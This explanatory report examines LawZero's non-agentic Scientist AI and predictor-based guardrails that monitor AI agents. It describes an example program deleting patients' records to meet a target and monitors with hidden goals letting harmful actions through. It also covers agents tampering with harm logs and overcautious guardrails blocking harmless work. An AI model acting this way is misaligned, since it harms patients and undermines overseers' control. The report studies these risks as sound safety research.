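Bengio said in the interview that the agent, like the predictor, would have an exponentially small chance of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a network with random weights could achieve only by extraordinary luck. Training would penalise departures from the Bayesian posterior, and an agent would have to depart far from it to do such harm.

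The argument about rare patterns of error could plausibly extend to an agent's estimates of harm. But in the hospital example, the program chose to delete patients' records using answers that could all have been correct. A theorem about harmful errors can't rule out harm from accurate answers to a badly chosen question, so protection against that has to come from the definition of harm.

That definition would also have to withstand optimisation pressure, because an agent searches for actions that reach its goal without counting as harm. Bengio and colleagues say that the definition doesn't need to be perfect for their analysis of the predictor, but that one able to withstand this pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem.

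Bengio's partial answer is to define harm in ordinary language. If the definition has several reasonable meanings, the predictor should spread its probability among them, and the system would probably reject an action that was harmful under any one of them. This could rule out a plan that technically avoids injuring patients but leaves them without treatment, though not a harm that no reasonable reading of the definition covers.

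Agents also make it harder to choose a safe response when the guardrail rejects an output. A predictor can withhold its answer, but an agent may be halfway through transferring patients between hospitals, when stopping could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that an agent would need a conservative default action or policy, but they don't explain how to find one.

How LawZero trains the agent may matter most. The paper warns that training the predictor on its own interactions with the world and their results would bring back the selection for consequences that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid. The mathematics for the predictor would then no longer apply. To keep the benefit of consequence invariance, the policy would have to learn from fixed data and the network's own estimates, without being rewarded for what it achieves after release.

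The paper allows some use of tools under strict conditions. The predictor may use a tool only to reduce the error in its answer to the current question, and it may treat the result only as information. It could search a database for known drug interactions, for example, but could not persuade a doctor to change a prescription to make the outcome easier to predict. Any new document must go through contextualisation before the predictor uses it. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, its developers should judge it by how much it improves the predictor's accuracy, not by its effects on the world.

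These rules fit a careful researcher better than an agent that runs a hospital. An agent's purpose is to change the world, so LawZero needs another argument to show that it can do this safely. The July 2026 paper does not provide one. It treats the design of a Scientist AI agent as out of scope and lists safety cases for agents built on a trusted predictor as future work. The claim that an agent would keep the guarantee therefore rests on Bengio's description of mathematics that the paper doesn't include.

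Experiments could test part of the claim before anyone trains a large agent. Researchers could build a small artificial world in which they know the real effect of every action, train a predictor on records from it, and let a policy search through more and more possible actions. They could then measure how often a harmful action gets past the guardrail when the policy and the guardrail share a network and when they don't. If that rate rose steeply as the search grew, even with joint training, it would be a serious problem for LawZero's plan.

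## Can systems that do not act keep up with agents?

A safe predictor would do little good if everyone used agents instead. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that people will use agents, for two reasons. The first is that people want work done, so whoever lets an AI system act will outcompete those who don't. The second is that a system that can choose what to compute, read or test will learn more than one that can't. The second argument is the more serious objection to LawZero's plan, because it implies that agents would eventually be better even at prediction.

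### Why people pay for action

People use Google Maps to get somewhere, so Gwern expects them to prefer a car that drives itself over directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly attributes AI companies' interest in agents to what their users want.

Keeping a person in the loop also sacrifices more output as AI improves. Gwern explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that speeding up one step of a process can't save more time than that step takes. Suppose an AI system needs eight hours to analyse a problem, and a person then spends two hours checking the result. Dropping the check cuts the total from ten hours to eight, which raises output by 25%. If a better system does the analysis in one hour, dropping the check cuts the total from three hours to one, which triples output.

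People may also stop adding much to the advice AI systems give them. In "advanced chess", where players can consult computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes a misclick.

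Amdahl's law implies that agents gain little speed over predictors when human approval is not the slow step. If a clinical trial lasts five years and people take a week to approve the plan, removing the approval step saves less than half a percent of the time. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

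Even an honest predictor might recommend using an agent, as in the earlier example of a plan to cure cancer. *Tools want to become agents* adds that this agent could be the predictor itself, because the best plan makes good use of everything the predictor's owner has, including the predictor.

An OpenAI survey offers some evidence of how much people value agents. The median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The question was hypothetical, and these researchers work for a company that sells agents. Even so, the economic argument for agents seems strong in software and other work where speed matters and mistakes do little harm.

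### Does choosing make a system more capable?

Gwern offers a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always decline to act and do whatever the tool would have done, so it can match the tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and has to plan far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. The proof is also about the best possible agents and tools, which may differ from the ones a company can train on a real budget.

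Choosing which tests to run can greatly reduce the number needed. Imagine 1,000 doses of a drug in increasing order, where every dose above some unknown level is toxic. A researcher who always tests the middle of the remaining range can find the level in about 10 tests, since each result halves the range. A researcher who tests doses in random order has to test the two doses on either side of the level, which takes about 670 tests on average.

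Gwern finds similar choices throughout machine learning. Attention mechanisms let a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. Other methods let it compute for longer on hard questions, pick the most useful training examples, or search for a better network design.

Most of these choices change nothing outside the computer. Gwern uses "agent" more broadly than LawZero does, so much of his evidence is compatible with Scientist AI. A predictor can focus on one paragraph rather than another without having preferences about the world, as long as training scores the choice by accuracy on fixed data. The drug search doesn't need a network with goals either, because a few lines of ordinary code can pick the middle dose and a person can run the test.

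AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a harder case. It first learned to predict people's moves from recorded games, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those games. LawZero's rules would let a predictor learn from records of self-play, because they treat the output of a program somebody has run as a factual observation. But a strong player has to produce those games first, and in AlphaGo's case that player was a network trained to win.

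Gwern also warns that human records leave out the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them. If a system were trained on records of careful drivers, its data might include hardly any skids, so it could predict poorly when one happened. An agent practising in a simulator could skid thousands of times. A predictor could learn from the simulator too, but someone would have to think to record the skids.

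### Can a system learn causes without experimenting?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the more fundamental objection that a system can't work out what causes what from correlations alone, however much data it has. The system also needs either causal assumptions or the ability to act.

Suppose 100 people report whether they exercise regularly and whether they sleep well. Forty-one do both, 41 do neither, nine only exercise and nine only sleep well. So 82% of the people who exercise also sleep well, compared with 18% of the others.

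Exercise might improve sleep, or good sleep might give people the energy to exercise. A third possibility is that half of them have low-stress jobs, which give them a 90% chance of exercising and, independently, a 90% chance of sleeping well, while everyone else has a 10% chance of each. The proportion who do both is then

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41,

exactly as in the reports. The three explanations can't be separated by collecting more reports of the same kind, because each gives those reports the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their relative odds unchanged.

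Experiments can separate them. Researchers could randomly choose who exercises, or who gets help sleeping well and who has their sleep disturbed.

| Explanation | Sleep well, if assigned to exercise or not | Exercise, if assigned good or poor sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise improves sleep | 82% or 18% | 50% or 50% |
| Good sleep leads to exercise | 50% or 50% | 82% or 18% |
| Low-stress jobs lead to both | 50% or 50% | 50% or 50% |

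The exercise experiment can't distinguish the last two explanations, so the researchers may need both experiments. Without either experiment, an honest predictor that started by treating the three explanations as equally likely would give someone assigned to exercise a (82 + 50 + 50) / 3 ≈ 61% chance of sleeping well. That estimate is reasonable while the question is unresolved, but it doesn't much help someone decide whether to take up running.

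One reply is that the training data would include the many experiments people have already run. Bengio and colleagues expect the data to contain medical studies and replicated measurements. Suppose the data include a record of an experiment in which researchers picked ten people at random to exercise, and eight of them slept well. By Bayes' rule, the probability that exercise improves sleep rises from one in three to about 77%.

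A commenter on the objection added that causes generally come before their effects, and that people are usually right when they describe one thing as causing another. Time order helps only a little. If people start exercising before their sleep improves, better sleep probably didn't cause the exercise, but a new job could still have caused both. People's causal descriptions contain more information, but the person who raised the objection replied that a system relying on them would be a "knowledge indexing AI" and not a scientist.

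That is a fair description of what such a system could do on questions nobody has tested. Answering those questions requires a new experiment, but the predictor doesn't have to run it. As in the earlier example of two theories of a disease, a predictor can help people choose an experiment, and they can add the result to the data for the next training run. According to the objection, reinforcement learning lets AI learn new causal models, but the intervention separates the explanations regardless of who carries it out or whether anyone is rewarded. The real disadvantage of a predictor is delay, since an agent connected to a laboratory could start its next experiment within minutes.

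### What agents achieved in 2025 and 2026

AI's most famous recent successes are in mathematics. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) say AI is solving extremely complex open problems at a remarkable rate. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

Finding a proof takes an enormous search, but it doesn't require changing the outside world. A reliable checker also makes up for a weak proposer. If only one suggestion in 100 is correct and the suggestions are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 is correct is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and the checker will identify it. LawZero's Explainer and predictor could in principle work this way. Training the Explainer to find valid proofs also seems compatible with consequence invariance, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on its effects. But AI companies' leading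 models were trained with reinforcement learning, so their success in mathematics doesn't show that a system without it could do as well.

Agents have more of an advantage in software, because they can run a program, see what breaks and try again. *METR Time Horizons* estimated in early 2026 that the length of task AI models could complete, measured by how long it takes people, was growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets, which suggests that expanding this training caused much of the speed-up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

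OpenAI has published figures on its own research. EconoTimes reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the increases may not be entirely due to better agents.

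The results varied greatly with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring mostly means noticing that something looks wrong, which a predictor could plausibly do, so some of the agents' most dependable work may not need much agency. The gap doesn't show that agency made them worse, since the coding tasks may simply have been harder.

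People also still make the most important decisions. OpenAI reported in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", but that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue (*Research acceleration*, 2026). High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work that researchers delegated, according to Fortune (2026).

### Choosing experiments without running them

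Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated choosing experiments from carrying them out, which makes their study especially relevant to predictors. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for pretraining a language model. The model under test, called the Researcher, described an experiment, read the results and decided what to try next, but it couldn't write or run experimental code. A second model, called the Coder, did that and was the same in every test. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one processor, or after 120 hours in total.

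Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder and limits. They took the best expert attempt on each problem as the baseline and measured how much computing each model needed to reach the same score. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match in about 17 hours of computing a result that took an expert 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly salary.

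Separating the two jobs did not measurably reduce efficiency. The older Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts when it acted as the Researcher, and 0.80 times as efficient when it did both jobs itself. The confidence interval for the ratio between these results runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so a moderate loss is still possible. Separation roughly doubled the cost, from $101 to $190 per attempt.

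This supports the idea that a system can choose good experiments and leave others to run them. It doesn't show that a system without goals could choose them, because the Researcher was an agent. Although the study removed its ability to run experiments, the Researcher still worked towards the highest possible score and adjusted its plans as results came in.

In another part of the study, Jaffe and Sherburn tested models in a role closer to that of a predictor. They gave the models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict each score. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 on the study's scale, and random variation in training meant that no method could get the error below about 0.21. The models had closed about half of the gap between these two figures, and on current trends they would close 90% of it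 by October 2030.

Models that choose experiments better than experts do are still only moderately good at predicting the results. Their success probably depends a lot on seeing results and adjusting later experiments, as Gwern's argument would suggest. A system that ranked experiments by prediction alone would benefit less from this feedback, although ordinary code could rerun the ranking after every result.

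Clear feedback also seemed to matter. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the practice scores from two models. The models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. Many scientific questions have no quick score, so agents may lose some of their advantage there.

*TasteVal* provided the problems, so it didn't test whether models can pick a good one. Hall and Myers compared new models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave language-model agents the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the researchers' broad directions but matched their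 concrete approaches much less closely. A proposal can be good without resembling anything people later published, so this comparison measures quality only indirectly. Still, both studies suggest that people currently contribute most in choosing what to investigate, a decision that a non-agentic system would leave to them anyway.

### Specialised predictors in science

Some predictors are already very useful without acting. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that biologists had determined, and it can predict the structures of other proteins without running an experiment. Language models with extra training on neuroscience papers have predicted study results better than human experts.

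Nobody seems to have given a specialised predictor and a general agent the same scientific problem and the same budget. The comparison might not be very informative, because an agent can use the predictor as a tool. A drug-design agent, for example, can use AlphaFold's predictions and also order laboratory tests. The predictor's advantage would have to come from safety, or from people trusting its answers more.

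### Could honesty improve capability?

Bengio and LawZero hope that their training method will not reduce capability and might increase it. The 2026 paper argues that accuracy and safety support each other, because the constraints that make a predictor accurate also penalise coordinated deception.

Honesty could plausibly help non-agentic systems keep up with agents. Training that never rewards a predictor for pleasing people gives it no incentive to sacrifice accuracy for approval. If the predictor learns one fact that explains many documents, it may also answer unfamiliar questions better than a system that learned how each kind of author writes.

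In *TasteVal*, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. A system trained to estimate its own uncertainty should make this mistake less often.

Nobody has published a test of LawZero's method, and according to the 2026 paper, competitive performance depends on assumptions separate from its safety argument. Two systems could approach the same accuracy in the long run but still differ greatly in accuracy on any budget a developer could afford.

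A predictor that learns from existing records may need more data and a larger network to match a system that chooses what to learn from, which could increase the risk of an inner optimiser. Developers could also deliberately reintroduce agency to close the gap. They might first let the system select its training data, then let it run experiments, and finally reward it for the results. Each change could make the system more capable, but rewarding it for what its experiments achieved in the world would end consequence invariance.

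The size of this gap is unknown. The drug example, with 670 tests versus 10, probably exaggerates it, because scientists don't choose their experiments at random and a predictor would benefit from their choices. Reinforcement learning is also inefficient. Gwern himself calls it "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", and today's agents start from networks already trained to predict an enormous amount of fixed text.

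*TasteVal*'s design could help to measure the gap between non-agentic systems and agents. A follow-up study could keep the problems and the Coder but replace the Researcher with a predictor and a short program that always picks the experiment with the best predicted result. Comparing this pair with an agent that had used the same total computing, including training, would show how much capability depends on having a goal. The program would itself be a simple agent, but people could read its goal in the code.

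## Can a predictor keep other AI agents from doing harm?

Even if companies keep building agents, they could use a predictor to check the actions those agents propose. The predictor estimates the probability that an action will cause a specified harm, and ordinary code blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Bengio proposed this when he introduced LawZero. It works like the guardrail on the predictor's own answers, but applied to another system.

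LawZero expects Scientist AI to be used first as a guardrail on other AI agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, the system would monitor models such as Claude and Gemini, and LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. A guardrail avoids part of the competition problem because companies could keep using their agents, except for the actions it blocked.

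### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company's agents propose a million actions in a week, and one in 10,000 would cause serious harm. The guardrail blocks 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the actions the guardrail blocks is harmful, even though it correctly allows 99% of harmless actions, because harmful actions are so rare. If one action in 100 were harmful, nearly half of the actions the same guardrail blocked would be harmful. To match that when harm is as rare as in the table, it could block only about one harmless action in 10,500.

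False alarms can still be worth having. If p is the probability of harm, L is the cost of the harm and c is the cost of blocking a harmless action, blocking is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c / (L + c).

If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as a needless block, the guardrail should block any action with more than about a 0.1% risk of causing it. It should then block an action with a 0.2% risk, even though 499 out of 500 such actions would do no harm.

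A threshold this low requires a predictor that can tell a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.2%. Checking whether a predictor can do this takes a lot of data, because among 10,000 actions that each have a 0.1% risk, only about ten will cause harm.

People could review the 10,094 blocked actions in the table, but at five minutes each that would take about 840 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may also start approving actions out of habit.

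### Listening to the most worried theory

The predictor's estimate of harm is an average over theories, so it can be low even if an unlikely theory predicts serious harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for a more cautious estimate. Suppose that one of the theories that fit the evidence is right, but nobody knows which. The highest estimate of harm among them then can't be lower than the true risk. In practice some theories are less plausible than others, so the difficulty is deciding which ones to consider.

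For example, suppose three theories started out equally likely, and the data has since changed their probabilities.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Risk of harm it predicts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| B | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| C | 5% | 60% | 3.0% |

The products sum to an average risk of 4.2%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action. But if C is true, the real risk is 60%.

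The paper's first method picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's predicted risk. Here it picks C and blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the method's risk estimate is never below the true risk. They assume that each observation is an independent draw from the same source, and that the true theory is on a countable list of distinct theories and has a prior above zero.

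Under these conditions, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable one. Write w₀ for its probability and h₀ for the risk it predicts, and w₁ and h₁ for those of the theory the method picks. Then

w₀h₁ ≥ w₁h₁ ≥ w₀h₀.

The first step holds because w₀ is at least as large as w₁, and the second holds because the method picks the largest product. Dividing by w₀ gives h₁ ≥ h₀. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

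Independence is unrealistic for an agent, whose actions affect what it observes next. The second method drops this condition. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction k of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest risk that any of the remaining theories predicts. If δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and

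k < δ × (prior of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's estimate, at any time or for any action.

The proof tracks 1/w₀ as data arrives, where w₀ is the true theory's probability. When the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1/w₀ never rises. It therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their stake by 20. Likewise, the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. The theory stays on the list as long as its probability stays above that level.

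In the example, each prior was one third, so if δ is 5%, k must be below about 0.017. Theory C has a probability of 5%, so it stays on the list and the guardrail uses theory C's estimate of 60%. A simpler version of the bound divides the largest product by δ times the prior. This gives 0.03 / 0.017, or about 1.8, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

### What the guarantee requires

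Whoever sets k doesn't know which theory is true, and a realistic prior could make k extremely small. If the prior halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, much as in the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The guardrail would then have to take account of theories almost that improbable, and some of them would probably predict disaster from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

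The true theory also has to be among the theories the system considers. In one of the paper's examples, a coin is fair, but the system considers only the theories that the coin favours heads or that it favours tails. However many tosses the system sees, it keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

Caution helps when the records of harm might be unreliable. Suppose one theory predicts injuries to patients and another predicts entries in the hospital's injury log. As long as the log is correct, no amount of data can show which theory is right. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both, so if tampering with the log counts as a harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to do so.

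### An experiment with an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten features that were either on or off, and a hidden pattern, one of 1,024 possibilities, determined which features increased the reward. The agent knew the features but had to learn the pattern from noisy rewards. It tended to choose arms it expected to give high rewards. If a single reward was too high, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the agent's aim conflicted with safety. Games lasted at most 25 turns.

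The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail and compared the two cautious methods with the ordinary average. They also included a guardrail that was given the true pattern.

With a low enough threshold, the average prevented every explosion and the cheating guardrail prevented nearly all of them. At a threshold of 10%, even the cheating guardrail often failed, because twenty-five turns with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion.

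The second cautious method's results depended heavily on k. It rejected almost every action when k was near zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. When k was near one, it rarely rejected anything and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. The first method was about as conservative as the second with a low k, although this experiment broke the first method's assumption of independent data.

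These results are discouraging for the cautious approach. Each pattern had a prior of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with a 5% chance of failure needs k to be below about one in 20,000, and the guardrail blocked almost everything at that end of the range. The settings that let the agent earn more gave no useful guarantee. When k was large, the risk estimate was usually too low for arms with a true risk of 50%.

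The experiment was also easier than real use, because a computer can calculate exact probabilities for 1,024 possibilities. A real guardrail would have to approximate them with a neural network and search for the worrying theories while the agent waited. The 2024 paper lists both as open problems, along with turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something a system can estimate.

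In LawZero's later design, the predictor works with statements in ordinary language and the Explainer proposes partial explanations, so nobody has to write out a complete theory of the world. But the guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper applies a conservative threshold to the predictor's averaged estimate, rather than searching for the plausible theory that gives harm the highest probability. The 2024 guarantee therefore doesn't apply to it.

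### What counts as causing harm?

Someone has to specify what counts as harm, and even "cause" has more than one reasonable meaning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts a causal account, in which a decision harms a person if it is a cause of harm, with a counterfactual account, in which it harms them if they would have been better off without that decision.

The counterfactual and causal accounts of harm can disagree when two agents do the same thing. Suppose two building-management agents each order a valve closed, and either order alone would cut off a hospital's water. On the counterfactual account, neither order harms the patients, because the other would have cut off the water anyway, but on the causal account both can count as harmful.

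LawZero's guardrail on its own answers compares releasing an answer with withholding it, which is close to the counterfactual account. If developers applied the same comparison to the agents' orders, and the predictor predicted both orders, the guardrail might calculate that neither added any risk.

### Delay and the limits of understanding

Checking every action takes time. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each gets a careful 30-second check, the checks add more than eight hours. Giving every action a quick check of a tenth of a second, and only the riskiest 1% a careful one as well, would add less than seven minutes. LawZero's predictor could work this way, since it can answer directly or use the slower Explainer. However, the careful check can't catch a harmful action that the quick check has already allowed.

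The predictor also has to understand what the agent is doing, though it doesn't always need to be as capable as the agent. It can recognise that deleting a hospital's only backup is dangerous without following the agent's reasons. Judging a new chemical process is much harder if the agent knows more chemistry than the predictor. An honest predictor might give such a process a 10% risk because it is unsure, and a low risk threshold would then block most of the agent's original work. If the training data contained no sign of the hazard, the predictor might instead give a risk close to zero. Gwern's argument that agents will eventually predict better than systems that don't act is therefore also a problem for guardrails, which would be weakest against the most capable agents.

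### When blocking an action does harm

Blocking a harmless action can cause harm if the action is urgent. In the earlier example, the guardrail prevented 95 harms and blocked 9,999 harmless actions. If one in 100 of those blocks caused an equally serious harm, the guardrail would cause about 100 harms, more than it prevented.

A guardrail would work better if it compared the risk of each action with the risk of doing nothing. Suppose an agent that manages a power grid proposes to cut off one district to prevent a wider blackout. The cut has a 5% risk of serious harm, but doing nothing has a 30% risk. A guardrail with a fixed limit of 1% would block the cut and leave people in greater danger, while one that compared the two risks would allow it.

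### Would it be better than a language-model monitor?

Companies can already ask an ordinary language model to judge an agent's actions. Iulian Serban, LawZero's senior director of research and development, said in the organisation's July 2026 announcement that Scientist AI would judge other systems' actions "more accurately and honestly". The announcement included no data comparing Scientist AI with ordinary language models.

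A non-agentic predictor may have some advantage over a language model as a monitor of other AI agents. A language model trained on human approval may have learned to give judgements that people like, and a monitor built from the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. If the monitor had unwanted goals, it might let a harmful action through to serve them. A predictor with no goals of its own would avoid that last problem, although it could still be wrong about which actions are harmful.

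Existing models may already be accurate enough for some of this work. The most accurate model's average error in Potash's tests would turn a true risk of 1% into an estimate of about 1.4%. An error of that size would seldom change a decision about a clearly dangerous action. But Potash gave the models the relevant evidence, whereas a monitor would have to find it in an agent's long and technical work.

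Developers can also train a monitor to estimate risk. *CORA* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate mobile phone apps. A small component, trained with extra weight on catching harmful actions, gives each proposed action a risk score. The researchers preferred a score to a written explanation because explanations can be poorly calibrated. They used example actions to set a risk threshold to keep harm within a chosen limit, adjusting for differences between the examples and real use. If an action scores above the threshold, a second model explains the problem and recommends stopping, asking the user to confirm, or having the agent reconsider.

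This gives some statistical control over harm without requiring a new way to train the underlying model. It is less suited to rare disasters, because if one action in 10,000 is harmful, a set of 10,000 examples will contain only about one harmful action. There are no examples of a catastrophe that has never happened. LawZero's predictor could in principle estimate the risk of one from what it has learned about chemistry, computers or people, and this is probably the best argument for preferring it.

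LawZero doesn't appear to have published a test of a guardrail in 2026. None of the three papers on its *Research* page tests one. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI.

To compare LawZero's predictor with a language-model monitor, researchers could give both the same proposed actions, information and computing power. They could set both to block the same share of harmless actions, then count the harmful actions each missed. They would need to include many harms unlike those in either system's training data, because LawZero's approach should have its largest advantage on those.

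LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), so its first product may not be a predictor trained from scratch. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, hopes to build LawZero's method into existing systems from companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. A guardrail built from an existing language model might judge risks well, but the 2026 safety argument would not apply to it.

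## How much research effort should non-agentic systems get?

Supporters of non-agentic AI make three separate proposals: to spend more on it, to favour it over research on making agents safe, and, most radically, to stop building general-purpose agents. A government could accept the first without the second by funding LawZero while still expecting most safety research to be about agents.

### Who supports each proposal?

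Bengio argues for more funding because nobody knows which approach will work. In his April 2026 interview with Wiblin, he called it "foolish" to put all the money into patching current systems with monitors that people don't trust. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, gives similar reasons for the government's support, saying that safety research "cannot be an afterthought", according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. He also describes LawZero as an investment in Canada's own AI capacity, which would be a reason to fund it even if agents were safe.

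Canada also funds other alignment research. In July 2025, it joined the Alignment Project, a British-led fund that offers researchers computing power and grants of up to $1.8 million (Government of Canada, 2025). Bengio is on the fund's advisory board, so he evidently doesn't think LawZero's method is the only one worth funding.

Yoshua Bengio comes closest to the stronger view that building predictors deserves priority over aligning agents. He told Wiblin that he didn't see a better path at present, and that he spends all his time on Scientist AI apart from policy work. He expects that developers will have to keep patching agents, because a sufficiently smart AI will find a way round each patch. But he doesn't reject agents altogether, since LawZero hopes to build one eventually.

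In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should stop the development of AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. In a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, he supports building many other forms of AI. A very capable Scientist AI could be general-purpose and smarter than people, but it wouldn't be autonomous, so his proposed ban doesn't clearly cover it.

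In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face oppose a narrower class of systems, those that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, because people could lose the ability to override them. Their five-level scale runs from a model whose output the program merely prints to these fully autonomous systems. They think semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

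This is an argument for limiting autonomy, which isn't the same as removing goals. A rule against full autonomy would permit the earlier hospital program, which deleted patients' records to meet a target. That program would be only about two levels up the scale, because people wrote its list of actions and the predictor's answers determined which one it carried out.

### What LawZero has and what it would need

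The sums involved differ enormously.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| LawZero's donations at its launch, June 2025 | US$30 million |
| LawZero's donations by August 2025 | More than US$35 million |
| Commitment from Canada and Germany, September 2026 | Up to C$300 million |
| Training a frontier-scale Scientist AI | Billions of dollars |
| Investment in advancing AI capabilities, per year | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

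The donation figures come from *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). The Gates Foundation's grant, of undisclosed size, supports work on safety benchmarks and algorithms, according to LawZero (2025).

LawZero (2026) announced the two governments' commitment on 16 September 2026. Bengio's figure of more than $200 million is probably the same commitment in US dollars. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

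The estimate of billions for a frontier-scale model comes from 80,000 Hours' summary of Bengio's interview. If the cost were US$2 billion, the two governments' commitment would cover about a tenth of it. That money could still pay for the smaller experiments that might persuade others to fund the rest. In October, Bengio wrote that LawZero had a plan to secure "billions more".

Aguirre's figure of "hundreds of billions" is for investment in capabilities, which covers far more than agents. Even if it meant only US$200 billion, the whole commitment to LawZero would equal about 0.1% of one year's investment, so the case for some extra funding is fairly easy to accept. Choosing between predictors and agent safety is harder, because money for agent safety is also scarce. For instance, C$300 million would pay for 166 of the Alignment Project's largest grants.

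### Comparing the chances of success

One way to compare the options is to estimate the chances that each method works, that it is ready before agents become dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and that companies adopt it. A method works if it would prevent a catastrophic loss of control that would otherwise happen. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument.

| | Full Scientist AI | Predictor used as a guardrail | Safer agents |
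|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| It is ready in time, if it works | 25% | 75% | 80% |
| Companies adopt it, if it works and is ready | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| All three | 1.5% | 4.5% | 7.2% |

In this example, a full Scientist AI is the most likely to work, but its overall chance of success is the lowest. Work on safer agents has an advantage because companies already build and sell agents and can include an improvement in their next model. The guardrail is in between. It is less likely to work than the full system, partly because the safety proof wouldn't apply to a guardrail built from an existing language model, but LawZero could finish it sooner and companies could add it to their existing systems.

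Adoption matters most for the full system because it is the least likely of the three conditions to be met. If the system were certain to work, its overall chance of success would rise from 1.5% to only 5%, and if it were certain to be ready in time, to 6%. Certain adoption would raise it to 7.5%, and is the only one of these changes that would put the full system ahead of safer agents. On these assumptions, a law requiring companies to use the system would help it more than a perfect proof of its safety.

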